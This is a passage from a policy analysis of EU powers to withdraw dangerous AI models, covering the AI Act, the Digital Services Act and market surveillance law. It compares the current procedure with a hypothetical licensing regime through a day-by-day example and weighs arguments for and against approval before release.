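Since the laboratory can't retrieve the copies, the Commission's next best option is to make them harder to find by dealing with the sites that host them. The most obvious law to use is the Digital Services Act, because sites that store files for the public are hosting services under it. These sites must let anyone report illegal content. They aren't liable for illegal content they don't know about, but they lose this protection if they learn of it and don't remove it quickly. The AI Act leaves these liability rules unchanged.

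It is hard to show that a copy of a withdrawn model is illegal content under the Digital Services Act, which defines this as information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or through its connection with some activity. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider stop supplying a model, but the request does not prohibit anyone else from sharing it. The Commission could argue that a site offering the model to Europeans is frustrating the request, but the AI Act contains no general ban on supplying a withdrawn model, and a court is unlikely to create one.

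Article 9 of the Digital Services Act sets out what an authority's order to remove content must contain, but the power to issue the order must come from another law. Neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act clearly provides that power for an unmodified copy of a lawfully released model.

The position would be different if someone stole the weights of a closed model and posted them online. The laboratory could complain that the upload violated its trade secrets, and a host that ignored a well-supported complaint could become liable. A model trained specifically to make child sexual abuse images might be illegal under national criminal law. In both cases, the legal basis for removal would come from outside the AI Act.

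The Digital Services Act also requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public security. This duty could help if a withdrawn model were spreading on a major social network, but specialised sites for AI developers may be too small for it to apply.

EU market surveillance law gives national authorities a more direct power. Under Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020, they can require online content that refers to a dangerous product to be removed or to carry a warning to users. If nobody complies, they can require internet companies to restrict access to the site. They can take either step only if the risk is serious and nothing else would work.

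This power applies to AI *systems* because the AI Act extends the market surveillance law to them. For models, the Act adopts only that law's right to be heard, so the Commission cannot use Article 14 to have a model's weights taken down. A national authority could probably use it against a website offering a "nudification" app, but not against one offering only the weights of the app's underlying model. Many open-source systems also fall outside the Act, because it covers them only if they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules.

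In practice, officials would probably have to ask hosts to cooperate. A host can remove a model under its own terms of service as long as it tells the uploader why. It may prefer to do so if the Commission has published test results showing a serious danger. Speed would matter more than legal force, because people could make more copies each day. If the files had spread to a peer-to-peer network, where users exchange files directly, officials would have no single host to ask.

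### People who modify or keep the model

The Commission can send a separate request to anyone who has changed a model enough to become the provider of a new version, but most of the 500 or so versions of R1 would almost certainly have fallen below the Commission's one-third guideline. A hobbyist who shares a version for free might also fall outside the Act, because it covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity".

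Versions that customers make through the laboratory's own interface are easier to deal with because the customer supplies the examples but the laboratory keeps the weights on its own servers. If a request covered every version from the same pre-training run, the laboratory could switch these off along with the original.

The AI Act does not require someone who merely keeps a copy at home to delete it. The same is true of a business that keeps one on a server, unless it uses the model in a system that an authority has banned. But if a business knows about a recall and keeps using the model, and the model then harms a customer, the recall notice could be good evidence in a claim for damages that the business knew of the danger.

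## What a licence would change, and what already stands in for one

The EU does not license AI models, so any comparison between a licence and the AI Act depends on how lawmakers would design the licence. Suppose a licence were needed only for models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and the authority had 90 days to decide on each application. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency has up to 210 days to assess an ordinary application for a new drug, not counting pauses while the company answers questions.

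### Who has to act, and who has to prove what

Once a company launches a model under the Act, it stays on the market unless the Commission acts, so a slow regulator leaves dangerous models on sale. A licence would instead keep a model off the market until an authority approved it, so delays would keep safe models from customers. Lawmakers could prevent this by treating an application as approved if the authority doesn't respond in time, as the EU's Services Directive normally does for business permits. The licence would then protect people only while the authority kept up with its applications.

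A licence would also put the burden of proof on companies, which would have to convince a regulator before launching a model. Under the Act, companies must assess their models and keep the evidence, but they do not have to convince anyone before launch. To have a model withdrawn, the Commission must show that this is necessary and appropriate. In September 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms* reported that companies would have to prove their compliance to operate in the EU, which sounds more like a licence than the Act's rules.

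A licence would matter most when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. If the available tests could not show whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, a licensing authority could refuse permission until the company provided better tests. The Commission could argue that poor testing itself breaches Article 55, but that would justify a fine more easily than a withdrawal.

A licensing authority would also know more about a model on release day than the Commission does now, because it would have had the application and 90 days to test the model. The Commission should at least know that the model exists and, if the company has signed the Code of Practice, should also have the company's own account of the risks.

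### One dangerous release, day by day

Suppose that a company has a new model ready on a Monday, which is day 0. The model runs on the company's own servers and has a flaw that the company's tests missed: with the right wording, anyone can get it to break into hospital computers. Outside researchers discover this three weeks after launch. Under the Act, the Commission's ordinary procedure might go like this:

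| Day | Step | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company launches the model | No approval needed |
| 21 | Researchers publish the flaw | Assumption |
| 25 | The Commission requests information | Assumption |
| 39 | The company replies | Assumption (the Commission sets the deadline) |
| 49 | The Commission orders access to the model | Assumption |
| 84 | Tests confirm the flaw | Assumption |
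| 91 | The Commission sends a draft withdrawal request | Assumption |
| 106 | The Commission can make the request | Legal minimum of ten working days for a reply |
| 113 | The company stops supplying the model | Assumption (the request sets the date) |

With a licence, the outcome would depend on whether the authority's assessors found the flaw. Every date below is an assumption, although day 90 would be a legal deadline if such a law existed.

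| Day | If the assessors find the flaw | If they miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company applies | The company applies |
| 90 | The authority refuses a licence | The authority grants a licence and the company launches |
| 111 | The model is still off the market | Researchers publish the flaw |
| 114 | The model is still off the market | The authority suspends the licence and supply stops |

Under the Act, the public could use the dangerous model for 113 days if the Commission followed its ordinary procedure. Under a licensing system, they could use it for 24 days if the authority made an emergency suspension, or not at all. In an emergency, the Commission could also confirm the flaw within three days and request a withdrawal without first hearing the company. If the company complied at once, supply would also stop on day 24. Without an emergency, a licensing authority would normally have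 to hear the company before suspending its licence.

The main benefit of a licence is therefore the chance to find the flaw before anyone can use the model. If assessors caught such flaws 60% of the time, the public would be exposed for about ten days on average (40% of 24 days). But every model, including the safe ones, would be delayed by 90 days.

A licence would also make a large difference if the company refused to stop. Once the authority suspended the licence, any further supply would be illegal. Under the Act, the Commission would instead have to begin the procedure for a fine. If it sent its preliminary findings on day 140, the company would by law have at least 21 days to reply, until day 161 or later. A fine might follow on day 224, and the model could still be on sale.

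### What a mistake costs

The Commission may leave a dangerous model on sale or withdraw a harmless one, and a licensing authority could make the same mistakes by approving the first or refusing the second. But waiting for a licence costs a company money even when the authority makes the right decision. A company that earns €1 billion a year in the EU could lose up to about €250 million during a 90-day wait if all its profit depended on the new model. It would probably lose much less, because it could keep selling the old one. But if it replaced its best model every six months, each new model would spend about half of that time waiting for a licence.

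Refusing a model before launch harms customers less than withdrawing it later, because nobody has built anything on it yet. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) treats the sudden loss of two American models in June as a warning about Europe's dependence on foreign technology. If an EU authority had refused those models before launch, Europeans would have missed their benefits, but no European business would have lost a tool it was already using.

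### Early notice under Article 52

The Act already requires some steps before release. Under Article 52, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. The notice must show that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. It therefore mainly covers how much computation the company used, and the company can complete it without running any safety tests.

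A company can argue in its notice that its model does not pose systemic risks despite its size. If the Commission rejects this argument, the model keeps its systemic-risk status and the company must meet the full duties. If a company fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk once it finds out. But the Commission cannot block a launch by rejecting the notice.

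Early notice can still be useful. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, it is especially important for models that companies plan to release as open source, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release. In the example above, officials might have saved several weeks after day 39 if they had used the notice to recruit experts and prepare tests.

### The Code's promise not to proceed

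Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's guide, notes that the Act also requires safety testing of models with systemic risk before they are first placed on the market, but lets providers use their own staff or outside testers.

A company that signs the Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), writes a *safety and security framework*, which explains how it will assess risks and which ones it will accept. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before launch and give the AI Office a copy within five working days of finalising it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models.

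For each model, the company also writes a *model report* covering its tests, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. The AI Office should receive the report by launch day. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later. In the example, the full report could arrive as late as day 21, the day the researchers published the flaw.

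Commitment 4, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is the promise closest to a licence. Signatories agree to develop, supply or use a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are too high, the company must deal with them before going ahead, which can mean holding the model back or, if it is already on the market, restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. A company that kept this promise would stop a dangerous launch sooner than any regulator could.

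The weakness is that the company that stands to profit from the release also sets the criteria, runs or commissions the tests and makes the decision. The AI Office can still challenge its reasoning. Under the chapter, signatories should generally use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If a company relied on a quick questionnaire when better tests existed, the Office could use this as evidence of a breach of Article 55. But the company does not need the Office's approval for its framework, report or launch.

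The July 2026 amendments make it harder to turn the Code into a licence. They removed the Commission's power to approve such a code by implementing act and so give it general validity throughout the EU. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that these codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a company complies with the law. The Commission must publish an assessment of whether the Code is adequate, but a favourable assessment would not make the Code binding on companies that have not signed it.

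### Outside checks on high-risk systems

High-risk AI systems must pass a conformity assessment before they can be sold, but general-purpose models don't need one. The provider usually does the assessment itself. The Munich software firm from the earlier examples would assess its own hiring tool, and nobody would have to approve the Californian model inside it. According to the European Parliament and Council, of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems can currently need an outside assessor.

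AI in regulated products follows the assessment rules for each product. Under the amended Article 43, on EUR-Lex, a manufacturer does not need an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If product law lets manufacturers assess their own products when they follow official standards, they can still do so, as long as they also follow standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

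The final AI Omnibus kept the proposed pre-market tests by the Commission, but only for a small group of systems. Under the new Article 75(1e), the AI Office is responsible for testing a high-risk system before release if the Office supervises that system and the Act requires an outside assessment. The Commission must give the tests to independent notified bodies, and the company pays for them.

These tests would apply, for example, if a laboratory used its own general-purpose model to build a tool that infers callers' emotions from their voices, because emotion recognition is one of the Act's biometric uses. If the laboratory had not followed official standards covering the requirements, it would need a certificate from a notified body before it could sell the tool. The notified body could refuse the certificate, or suspend or withdraw it later. The certificate would work much like a licence,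 but only for the tool, so the laboratory could still sell the model. The rules that make such a tool high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

The table shows how much control the Commission has over each of these steps.

| Step before release | Can the Commission refuse it? | Can the Commission revoke it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice under Article 52 | No, but it can reject arguments against systemic-risk status | There is no permission to revoke |
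| Framework and model report | No, but it can challenge poor work under Article 55 | There is no permission to revoke |
| Decision to go ahead under the Code | No, the company decides | No, but it can request a withdrawal after launch |
| A provider's own conformity assessment | No | No, but an authority can act against the system |
| Outside assessment arranged by the AI Office | Yes, through the notified body | The notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate |

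### The Commission's case for the present law

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause in AI development to let safety research catch up. Asked about this, a Commission spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, as Soares reported. The reasoning, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), is that the Act makes companies assess and reduce risks under threat of massive fines or even bans. In a speech summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, also called the Act a strong basis for dealing with the problem and argued that regulation can help innovation by building trust.

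The Commission has a good case for regulating without licences. Companies know their own models best and already have to test the most advanced ones before launch. Safe models reach customers without a 90-day wait. In an emergency, the Commission could take a hosted model off the market about as quickly as a licensing authority could.

But this depends on someone discovering the danger and on the company agreeing to stop. The Commission has also not yet shown that it can use its strongest powers. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If so, it has one of the main tools of a licensing authority, although lawyers dispute how far the Act covers unreleased models. The company could still launch its model before the tests were finished.

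The Commission's own position has also become less clear. In September it joined the leaders of 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). That call is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's claim that nothing is missing, although it does not contradict it outright, because the leaders were also considering an international oversight body and the EU cannot impose its rules worldwide.

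### The case for using the powers first

The open letter of November 2026 came from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy and safety. Its supporters think the Commission has useful powers and should use them. In Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow its information requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also want the EU to be able to verify what companies tell it.

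This would be quicker than passing a new law, and it would narrow the gap in what the regulator knows without delaying every launch. If the AI Office in the example had started checking the company's hacking tests on launch day and found the flaw on day 14, it could have made an urgent request that day, a week before the researchers published anything. Companies that expected such checks would also have a reason to test more carefully beforehand.

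Full enforcement would still leave the public exposed for those two weeks, and the Commission would still have to justify a withdrawal. Enforcement also requires staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. The July amendments require the Office to have adequate resources but leave the amount to the EU's budget procedure. A licensing authority would need at least as many experts, because it would have to examine every advanced model, not just the suspicious ones.

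### Doubts about product law

Some experts doubt that product-safety law suits general-purpose AI. Unlike a kettle, an AI model can change after release and cause harm while still in the laboratory. Gianmarco Gori, the legal researcher who called the Act "product legislation", told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release.

The Commission's scientific and ethics advisers raised a broader concern in a joint statement of 16 November 2026. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* argues that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". The advisers want stronger testing for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse, while lower-risk uses could move faster. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that make it.

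The case for checking models before release is strongest where a deployment is hard to reverse, because a later order may come too late. But an ordinary release licence would share some of product law's weaknesses. It would cover the version that assessors saw, so lawmakers would have to decide which updates needed a new application. It would also have done little about the incidents of 2026, which happened during testing. To prevent those, the law would have to require a licence to train or test a model. The Act may already go further than a release licence would. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act's scope.

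*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of 76 experts, gives some support to checks before release. Depending on the type of risk, 62% to 87% of the experts agreed that outside audits before release would be effective, and 70% to 86% said the same of risk assessments before release. Agreement was highest, at 70% to 91%, for incident reporting and sharing security information, which mostly help after something has gone wrong. These figures are opinions about what would work, not measurements, and an audit need not give anyone the power to refuse a launch.

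### The case against prior approval

Opponents of prior approval worry about cost, delay and open models. In The54's open letter *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (October 2026), a coalition of European entrepreneurs and scientists warns that Europe is falling behind, with a fraction of its rivals' money and computing power. Its first demand is "Simplification over Suffocation". The letter is about European competitiveness in general, but its reasoning also applies to a licence.

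A large American laboratory could pay for the lawyers and tests and wait 90 days for a licence, whereas a young European company might run out of money. Officials might also be too cautious, because the public would blame them for approving a model that caused a disaster but would rarely notice a useful model that arrived late. A developer that gives its model away has no sales to pay for an application. If every modified version also needed a licence, the hobbyists and small firms that improve open models would probably stop.

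These are good arguments against a broad licence. They are weaker against one that covers only models trained with at least 10^25 operations, because few companies train models that large and applying would cost little compared with training. Lawmakers could also exempt minor modifications.

Open models are the hardest case for licensing. A licence could harm the public most there, because researchers and small firms would have to wait for models that they can study and adapt freely. It could also protect the public most, because a provider cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. Only refusing a licence before release would be fully effective, and only if the weights were not released elsewhere.

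### What a licence would and would not fix

An EU licence would not stop a company from publishing a model's weights in the United States, and people in Lyon could then download them. It also would not stop someone from stealing the weights and posting them online. Revoking a licence would not erase copies on private computers, and assessors would still miss dangers that their tests did not cover.

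A Commission request under Article 93 binds only the provider, so a cloud company with its own copy of an open model can keep selling access to it. A licensing law could ban everyone from supplying an unlicensed model in the EU, so authorities could act against the cloud company directly. The ban would also make it much easier to treat a public copy of the model as illegal content under the Digital Services Act.

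Lawmakers could get part of this benefit without a licence. They could ban the supply of a model after the Commission has had it withdrawn, and let the Commission enforce the ban against anyone. They could also require a waiting period for models whose weights a company plans to publish, such as 30 days between the model report and the release. The company would not need permission, but officials would have time to test the model and object while there was still only one copy to control. Both changes would need new legislation.
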